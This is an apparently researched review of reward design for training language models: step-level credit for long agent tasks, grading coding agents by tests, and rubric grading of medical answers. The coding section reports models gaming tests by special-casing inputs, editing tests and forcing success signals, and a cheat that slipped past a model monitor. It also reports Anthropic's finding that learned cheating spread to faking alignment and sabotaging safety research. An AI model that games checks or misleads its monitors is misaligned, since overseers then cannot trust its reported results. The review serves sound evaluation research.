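When trained on the final score alone, the agent averaged 65 turns on Fine Cut and 32 to 38 on the other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which a single score cannot separate.

To check this, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash mark every turn in one set of the untrained model's test attempts. They measured the mixture as

2 · min(good, bad) / (good + bad),

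which is 0 if all the marked turns are of one kind and 1 if they split evenly. Fine Cut scored 0.651, and the other tasks scored between 0.297 and 0.390. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, partly because the same model supplied the marks used in training. Fine Cut is also the only task whose final score comes entirely from a model's judgement, so its length may not be the only reason that the final score taught the agent less.

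The side effects may also have done less harm on Fine Cut. The untrained agent already used 87 turns on these tasks, and the fixed-weight agent used 85. On the other three tasks, the average rose from between 15 and 22 turns to between 70 and 85. The turn marks could therefore improve what the agent did on Fine Cut without making its attempts longer.

### Credit that depends on a correct answer

Another way to restrain extra rewards is to pay them only to attempts that succeed. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, trained models to answer questions about collections of documents totalling about 128,000 tokens. Each question followed a chain of linked Wikipedia articles, so the researchers knew which people, places and things a sound answer should pass through. They gave checklist credit, c, for the share of these names that appeared in the response, divided by the highest share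 in the group. A correct answer earned

0.7 + 0.3c,

and a wrong answer earned nothing.

They compared this with a rule that also gave wrong answers a credit of 0.3c. A model can raise that credit by listing names from the documents without working out how they connect. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over five benchmarks was 59.0 when only correct answers earned checklist credit and 57.1 when every answer did. The untrained model averaged 53.3, and training on answer correctness alone brought it to 53.7. During training, the rule that gave credit to every answer led to fewer correct answers but a higher total reward, because wrong answers also added to the total.

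The advantage came mainly from two benchmarks, and on a third the rule that always gave credit did slightly better, by 45.5 to 44.1. Lin and colleagues compared the rules only on this model. Conditional credit also doesn't make a large weight safe, since raising the checklist's share from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the average to 57.1.

The conditional rule helped limit response length. Around update 120, many responses reached the 32,000-token limit before giving an answer and earned no reward, and the model went back to shorter responses for a while. In the trailer experiment, an attempt that ran out of turns still kept the credit for its individual turns, which may be why the fixed-weight agent did not correct itself.

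If every attempt at a task fails, the conditional rule gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from them. To avoid this, the Agents-A1 Team at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reversed the rule in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) and gave checklist credit only to failed attempts, so that training could favour near misses over attempts that achieved little. That makes sense for very hard tasks, but it relies on a checklist that a failing agent cannot easily satisfy.

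### Evidence from other long tasks

Zhao and colleagues trained one small model only on video editing, for 50 updates, and other models judged the turns and much of the final work. Their finding about long tasks therefore needs support from other studies, and the evidence so far is mixed.

The closest replication, *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), trained the same Qwen3.5-9B to fix software bugs. It scored each attempt +1 or −1 for its result and added or subtracted a smaller amount for each stage of the work. The run without stage scores improved for 15 updates but was back near its starting level by update 20. The run with stage scores was still improving when it ended at update 30.

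The stage marks also needed protection against hacking, because a language model judged some of them. When the researchers removed their penalty for repeated and empty commands, the agent learned to rerun commands and print placeholder text to satisfy the judge. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, was 49.4% without the penalty and 56.0% with it.

Excluding penalties, a success always earned at least 0.5 and a failure at most −0.8. Ranking successes above failures didn't prevent the hacking, probably because it makes no difference in a group where every attempt fails. There, only the stage marks distinguish one attempt from another.

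Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that final results can be enough if the agent tries each task more often. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of n attempts contains both with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a hard task with p = 0.05, this probability is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, reducing the group from 32 attempts to 8 lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, although the smaller groups also gave the agent less data to learn from.

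Pu and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on software repair, with 16 attempts per task and no marks for steps. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. This suggests that the decline in the *Lean4AgenticRL* run without stage marks came from its training settings rather than from a general limit on final rewards. But Pu and colleagues did not test marks for individual turns, which might have improved their results further.

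Their argument also applies less directly to the trailers. Zhao and colleagues used only eight attempts per task, but the final scores allowed partial credit, so the agent could still learn from a group of attempts even if none of the edits was very good.

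## Code judged by whether its tests pass

The software-repair agents in the previous section earned most of their reward when a set of tests passed. A test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. Tests run quickly, need few resources and don't depend on anyone's opinion, so developers use them both to train coding agents and to rank them. But they check only some of what a program might do, and they usually don't measure whether another programmer could read the code or build on it.

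### How a coding task gets its score

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the usual method. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, paired with the change that fixed it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it shows whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

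The grader records a report that the tests passed, and an agent can produce that report without working code:

- It can special-case the tests, by recognising their inputs and returning the expected answers.
- It can edit or delete the tests.
- It can force a success signal, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by making the test program report success whatever happens.

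*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found language models using versions of all three. Some models also wrote functions that counted how often a test had called them, so that they could return different answers for the same input.

Each method requires a different kind of access. Special-casing requires some knowledge of the tests, and editing the tests requires permission to change them. Forcing a passing signal usually requires the agent's code to run in the same place as the grader. Writing more tests makes special-casing more work but doesn't hinder the other two methods.

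### Passing changes that maintainers would reject

Code can pass its tests and still be unusable as written, even when the agent that wrote it did not cheat. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks that had taken the developers of two large open-source projects between 20 minutes and four hours each. The agent, which could not see the tests, passed them 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that the projects could merge into their main code without further work.

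Four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other faults such as verbose or brittle code. One did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing change, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Apart from missing functionality, changes that failed the tests had faults at similar rates, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

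Four changes are a small sample, however. If half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, a sample of four would still include none of them about 6% of the time. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and the reviewers were not the maintainers who decide what to merge.

In a larger follow-up on SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks, and 47 human changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so maintainers' decisions are a noisy criterion as well as a broad one.

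METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points before it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and had their changes accepted on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after allowing for noise, although these averages put the share slightly above 40%.

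The maintainers rejected some changes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, others because they broke other code, and others because they did not fix the issue. Among changes that passed the tests, those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to fix the issue more often than those by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the maintainers also accepted many more changes from the newer model. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

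The choice of criterion also affects estimates of what a model can do. METR often describes a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, that length was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

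The models had one attempt at each task, without the chance human contributors usually get to respond to a reviewer. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on the models' ability, and suspects that better prompting would close much of it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The tests' narrow scope can explain this gap even if the agents had no control over the tests. The agents couldn't see the tests, and in the first study METR excluded attempts that had found the human solution online. The tests missed bad documentation and clumsy code because they weren't written to check for either.

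### Tests that contradict the instructions

To measure cheating, Zhong and colleagues made tasks that no model could pass honestly. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests. In one version, it changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. In the other, it kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that still passed with the original human fix or with no change to the code.

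They told the models to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and not to modify the tests. The models could read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. Any pass counted as cheating, so the ideal score was zero. The table shows how GPT-5's cheating rate varied.

| Benchmark | Altered tests | Conditions | Cheating rate |
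|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One wrong answer | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Contradictory | Strict, with an option to stop | 9% |
| LiveCodeBench | One wrong answer | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory | Looser instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contradictory | Strict instructions | 1% |

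On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time. The average across all models tested was 38%. Stronger models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

All the instructions forbade editing the tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code to fit it. On LiveCodeBench, the strictest wording reduced cheating without significantly changing scores on the original problems. Its effect varied by model, and o3 still cheated on 33% of the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems.

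Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person reduced o3's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, a model that failed a test kept receiving feedback and had to try again. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

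Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but lowered scores on the original tasks, since models can legitimately learn from reading tests. Making the test files read-only restored honest performance and worked especially well with Claude Opus 4.1. When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on contradictory tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, and read-only files don't prevent special-casing or rigged comparisons.

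A pass on these tasks always breaks the instructions, but it doesn't always show that the model meant to cheat. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace two outdated setting names in Django, a web framework. The altered test required the outdated name to take priority when a user supplied both the old and new names. The model wrote code that did this and justified it as keeping older programs working. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, was monitoring the work and accepted the excuse. Having a model read the whole attempt is a broader check than running tests, but model monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating across all the SWE-bench transcripts, compared with 86% to 89% on the simpler LiveCodeBench problems.

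The results also come from tasks that models cannot complete honestly, and models may cheat less often when they can succeed. But they do cheat on ordinary tasks. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR's estimate of the model's capabilities depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

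### How the expected grader affects cheating

Researchers tested in 2026 whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheats out of habit or in response to how it expects to be graded. In one experiment, the model had to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one of the six tests treated 7 as not prime. The model could read the script that calculated its reward. It added a special case for the faulty test more often when the script gave credit only for passing all six tests than when it gave credit for the fraction passed. Changing the size of the partial credit made no difference, so the model seems to have responded to whether a program without the special case would earn any credit.

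Another task was to add a check that blocks new changes unless all of a project's code passes a type checker, a program that looks for mismatched kinds of data. The project already contained 258 such errors. In 69 of 100 attempts, the model left them unfixed and typically wrote a check that examined only the files in the latest change. It did this less when the researchers warned it that a grader would read the check. The warning had less effect when it described the grader as a simple pattern-matching script than when it described a senior engineer. When warned about the script, the model often included a command meant to match the script's pattern but made it run only in some cases.

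A third experiment started from a model's attempt to speed up a chart without changing how it looked. The project's automatic test for both requirements was off, and the model was close to submitting a faster chart that looked wrong. The researchers reran the attempt from that point many times. Telling the model that the test was back on eliminated the cheating, while telling it that the test was still off had at most a minor effect. This kind of cheating was rare to begin with (2 of 77 attempts), so the experiment shows that a model's expectations about checks can influence whether it cheats, but not how often they do.

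These results suggest that a broad requirement gives little protection if the model believes nobody will enforce it. The written task covered the chart's appearance, but the model's behaviour depended on what the automatic tests would check.

### Correct work that fails

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or task description for 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, and the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

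In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. The tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests begin. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

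OpenAI called the first kind of test "narrow" and the second "wide". It later renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", which fit better. Requiring a particular function name doesn't broaden a criterion's scope, because it adds a condition without covering more of what users care about.

A model can pass such tests if it has learned details of the answer that the task description leaves out. One Django task requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks and their fixes from memory. It concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during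 training, stopped reporting them, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its 731 public tasks. Software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken, and a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

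By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of these tasks. Even if every task they failed was one the engineers considered broken, they must still have passed other such tasks making up 14.4% of the benchmark. Weak tests could account for at most 9.4 points of that. For the remaining 5 points, the models had to satisfy tests that didn't match the description, by guessing well, remembering the answer or finding the published fix. Agents often look up the answer when they have access to it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that 63% of one model's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the fix.

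### What faulty tests teach a model

In training, a test that rejects correct work adds noise and can also reward cheating. If no honest solution can pass, every honest attempt in a GRPO group scores zero, and only an attempt that special-cases the tests is rewarded. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative forum essay, argues that a model trained on such tasks learns to look for the grader and satisfy it instead of following the request. The essay also suggests that training tasks rarely reward a model for reporting that it is stuck after a long effort, so models learn to keep going by any means available. The effect of the option to stop in *ImpossibleBench* is consistent with this, at least for the OpenAI models.

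Repairing the tests might not be enough to prevent cheating. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave a model permission to special-case incorrect tests and collected its solutions to Python problems. They removed every solution that special-cased a test, then trained a model on the rest without that permission in the prompt. The trained model still cheated far more often than before training. The training solutions were honest, so the tendency probably came from the reasoning that led to them.

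Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including faking agreement with its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research.

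Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the problems persisted when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but this no longer led to other bad behaviour in the same way. This suggests that the wider harm came from learning to cheat against its developers' wishes, and not just from learning how to fool a test.

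### Grading the whole change

One response to the limits of tests is to grade everything a maintainer would look at. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, attempted this in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers built 150 tasks from their projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria for each task. Some criteria are "blockers", which cover faults that would stop a merge, such as incorrect behaviour or changes to unrelated code. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, including those for style and readability.

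Ordinary tests check behaviour, and limits on files and changed lines keep the agent from rewriting too much. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, to see whether they are any good. A language model assesses style and design. For some tasks, another model adapts the reference tests to the names and wording the agent chose, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

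Before adding a task to the benchmark, the maintainers also wrote a lazy or incorrect solution and tried to get it to pass, then wrote an unusual but valid one to see whether it failed. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro, but its announcement is inconsistent about whether the figure covers only bad solutions that pass or all grading errors.

When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Some of its failures did not affect how the program ran. In one task, it had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, it used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the same place. The output was identical, but the maintainer would not accept the change without consistent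 use of the function, because the shortcut would break if somebody later changed where warnings go.

That reason is sensible, but it resembles the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where working code failed tests because of implementation details. The difference is whether the detail matters to the people who will maintain the code, and maintainers don't always agree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged.

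Adding blockers makes cheating harder, but it also makes this problem worse. If each blocker wrongly rejects 3% of good solutions, independently of the others, ten blockers together reject 26% of them.

Quality criteria make it harder for a bad solution to pass, but no number of them can detect a copied answer, because a maintainer's own fix should meet them all. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that the next version of the benchmark handles copying separately. It allows legitimate use of the internet but gives zero to any attempt flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution.

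Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October, with tasks from more projects and stricter requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on the new version.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
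| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models were within 8 points of one another on version 1.1, but they are spread over nearly 22 points on version 2.0, and SWE-2 has fallen from third place to last. This may be because some models had become better suited to the earlier tasks than to maintainable programming in general. But Cognition made the tasks larger and the grading stricter at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the drop came from the broader criterion.

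## Medical answers graded by checklist

Cognition graded code partly by checklist because tests miss much of what maintainers care about. Medical advice has no tests, so it is even harder to grade. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever" to a chatbot, the reply has to be correct, safe and easy to act on, but there is no answer key to compare it with. Researchers therefore give each question a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each item. Developers can then see why an answer lost marks, which they can't see from a single overall rating.

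The reward is usually a weighted sum. If item i has weight wᵢ, and the verdict gᵢ is 1 when the judge accepts the item and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

R = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A rubric covers many features of an answer, but each item is a narrow event. Most of the experiments below use RubricHub, a dataset of rubrics written by language models, with about 30 items per medical question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes the rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence could answer the question, but the rubric has 16 items. One item requires a brief, direct statement. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two names for the condition, each used at least twice.

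### How easy items make up for a critical one

Suppose the rubric for the feverish baby has one critical item, telling the parent to seek urgent care, with a weight of 3, and four easy items, such as a reminder about fluids, with a weight of 1 each. An answer that meets only the easy items scores 4/7, or 0.57, while one that meets only the critical item scores 3/7, or 0.43. If these were two attempts in the same group, GRPO would favour the one that left out the urgent advice.

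A weight above 4 would reverse the order, but with 29 easy items the critical one would need a weight above 29. Even then, an answer would earn the same credit for each easy item whether or not it included the critical advice. Mentioning fluids is easier to learn than recognising an emergency, so a model is likely to learn the easy items first during training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an extra checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as the reward changed when they only reworded the answer.

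They then trained Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum and scored it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The model's coverage of the criteria for each question rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness is scored on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

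Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weight of the critical items, which made up 13.5% of the total, and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting. If all the weights had started equal, this change would have given the critical items about 38% of the positive weight, close to the 43% in the example above. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

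An answer can also earn credit for items it doesn't meet, if the judge makes mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how training exploits such mistakes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that had no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

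Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where N is 1 for a newly accepted item and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly accepts ten items of equal weight and the panel rejects four of them unanimously, the rate is 40%. Items that split the panel don't count, which makes this a cautious estimate.

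| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28% |

The rate showed no upward trend with the strong judge. With the weak judge, medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

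Some of the strong judge's rate may reflect reasonable disagreement. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of medical and science answers, the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, while the weak judge did worse. A rising rate also doesn't prove that answers are getting worse, because it would rise if the policy ran out of real improvements.

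HealthBench provides evidence that the medical answers did get worse. The table shows the scores out of 100 that another model, GPT-4.1, gave the answers on 1,000 HealthBench cases.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then fell, but stayed well above the untrained model's. The paper reports a loss of 25% of the earlier gain, but its scores work out to a loss of about 19%. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then barely changed.

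Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much less likely the same text was without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns what rubrics usually contain. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weak judge's own scores could not have served as a warning, because they kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

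### How judges misapply an item

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of the 53,447 false credits in the four runs and sorted the explanations into three groups. One of their sample items asks an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge could wrongly accept an answer in any of these ways:

- It accepts part of a compound requirement (36.0% of cases), for example if the answer compares the two increases but never mentions dilution.
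- It treats something implied as if the answer had stated it (34.6%), for example by inferring the comparison from a remark that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy.
- It matches too loosely (29.4%), for example by accepting a general passage about how blood changes in pregnancy.

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. The instructions already told every judge to accept a compound item only if the answer met every part of it, so clearer instructions alone may not prevent these mistakes.

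### What no item asks about

Even a judge that never made these mistakes would check only what the items cover. An answer that meets every item but also recommends a dangerous dose gets full marks unless one of the items is about the dose. Similarly, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

To check for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

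| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 500 questions, items that did this carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it could be wrong or irrelevant. During training, the share of inclusion items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and unwanted-content items they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. These figures are correlations, and the researchers did not test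 whether changing the balance of items would prevent the decline.

The size of the reversal also depends on the instructions for the overall judgement. The panel was told to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one, which probably counted against the trained model. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench questions. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model on 57% of those where both kinds of comparison had a clear winner.

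Broad judgements can also vary greatly between judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models compared answers from before and after training on a weighted sum. Neither judge saw a rubric. On medical questions, both preferred the answers from before training, in 66% and 94% of the pairs with a clear winner. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the earlier answers in 1% and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. A developer who replaced the science rubric with an overall judgement would reach opposite conclusions about the training depending on which of these judges they used.

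### Would more explicit criteria help?

In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to compressing many human concerns into a simple score. They recommend making criteria more explicit through separate scores for different qualities, feedback on individual steps, and rubrics, and conclude that these measures leave a policy fewer loopholes. But policies exploited RubricHub's rubrics, which are already very explicit.

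The survey bases its case on other researchers' work, including reports that checklists written for individual instructions help models follow those instructions. But it also lists rubric grading among the settings in which policies exploit judges. Mahmoud and colleagues showed that training on a rubric can make answers worse overall, but they didn't train a policy on an overall rating for comparison, so their results can't show whether a rubric is easier or harder to exploit than an overall rating.

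Two later experiments come closer to this comparison. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge read the same checklist as a whole and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. The policy trained on that score reached 36.7 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the policy trained on the weighted sum, and also had higher coverage. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a medical policy with a reward based only on whether a grader preferred its answer to the original model's. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred this policy to the original on 65.4% of questions, compared with 3.1% for a policy trained on the weighted sum. But the policy trained on preferences met fewer rubric items, 27.5% by weight compared with 35.7%.

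A win or a loss contains much less information than 30 verdicts, so these results are evidence against the idea that a more detailed reward is always harder to exploit. They don't show that explicit criteria are useless, because the training judges in both experiments still considered them. The test in *Eat Your Precision* was also an overall comparison, which favours a policy trained on overall comparisons.

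The weighted sum reduces the verdicts on separate criteria to a single number. In the fever example, an answer that meets only the four easy items gets the same reward, 4/7, as an answer that meets the critical item and one easy item, even though the verdicts on the individual items differ. More explicit criteria would help only if the method of combining them kept the distinctions that matter.

### Grouping items that must all hold

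When an answer can be checked, as in the document questions that Lin and colleagues used, a designer can withhold checklist credit unless the answer is correct. Medical answers can rarely be checked this way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead sorts each rubric's items into two to five groups and adds a group's weight to the score only if the answer meets every item in the group. This is similar to scoring a mathematical solution by its worst step instead of its average. For clinical questions, the groups follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. Each group also has a failure clause, which withholds the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

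In the fever example, suppose the critical item and two easy items form a group with a combined weight of 5. The other two easy items form a group with a weight of 2. An answer that misses the critical item can now score at most 2/7 instead of 4/7. But an answer that gives only the critical advice scores zero, because its group is incomplete. Grouping therefore stops easy items from making up for a critical one in the same group, but it doesn't reward the critical item on its own.

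The full method raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Grouping the original items without rewriting them raised appropriateness to 34.9, so most of that gain came from the grouping. The all-or-nothing rule seems less important, since giving each group partial credit worked almost as well (36.3). So did giving the whole checklist a single score, and none of these methods adds up items one at a time.

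Appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can raise its total by writing more, and answers averaged about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which judged appropriateness, had also written the groups, but the result changed by less than two points when a different model wrote them.

### Leaving out items at random

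Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum but left out a random 30% to 50% of the checklist items at each training step. They scored all attempts at a question on the same remaining items, so the attempts could still be compared fairly. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a summary then gets credit for it only at some steps.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked Qwen's answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the stronger judge's scores with no items left out and with about half omitted. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

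| Benchmark | Peak, all items | Peak, half left out | Late, all items | Late, half left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

The main benefit of random omission was a smaller decline late in training. Stopping the ordinary medical run at its peak would have produced a higher score than the late average with random omission, but a developer would need a stronger judge or another warning sign to know when to stop.

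The medical gain may also be partly luck, because nearly all the results come from single runs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on all items scored 23.2 late in training. One run that left out half the items scored 26.2, but a repeat scored 23.1.

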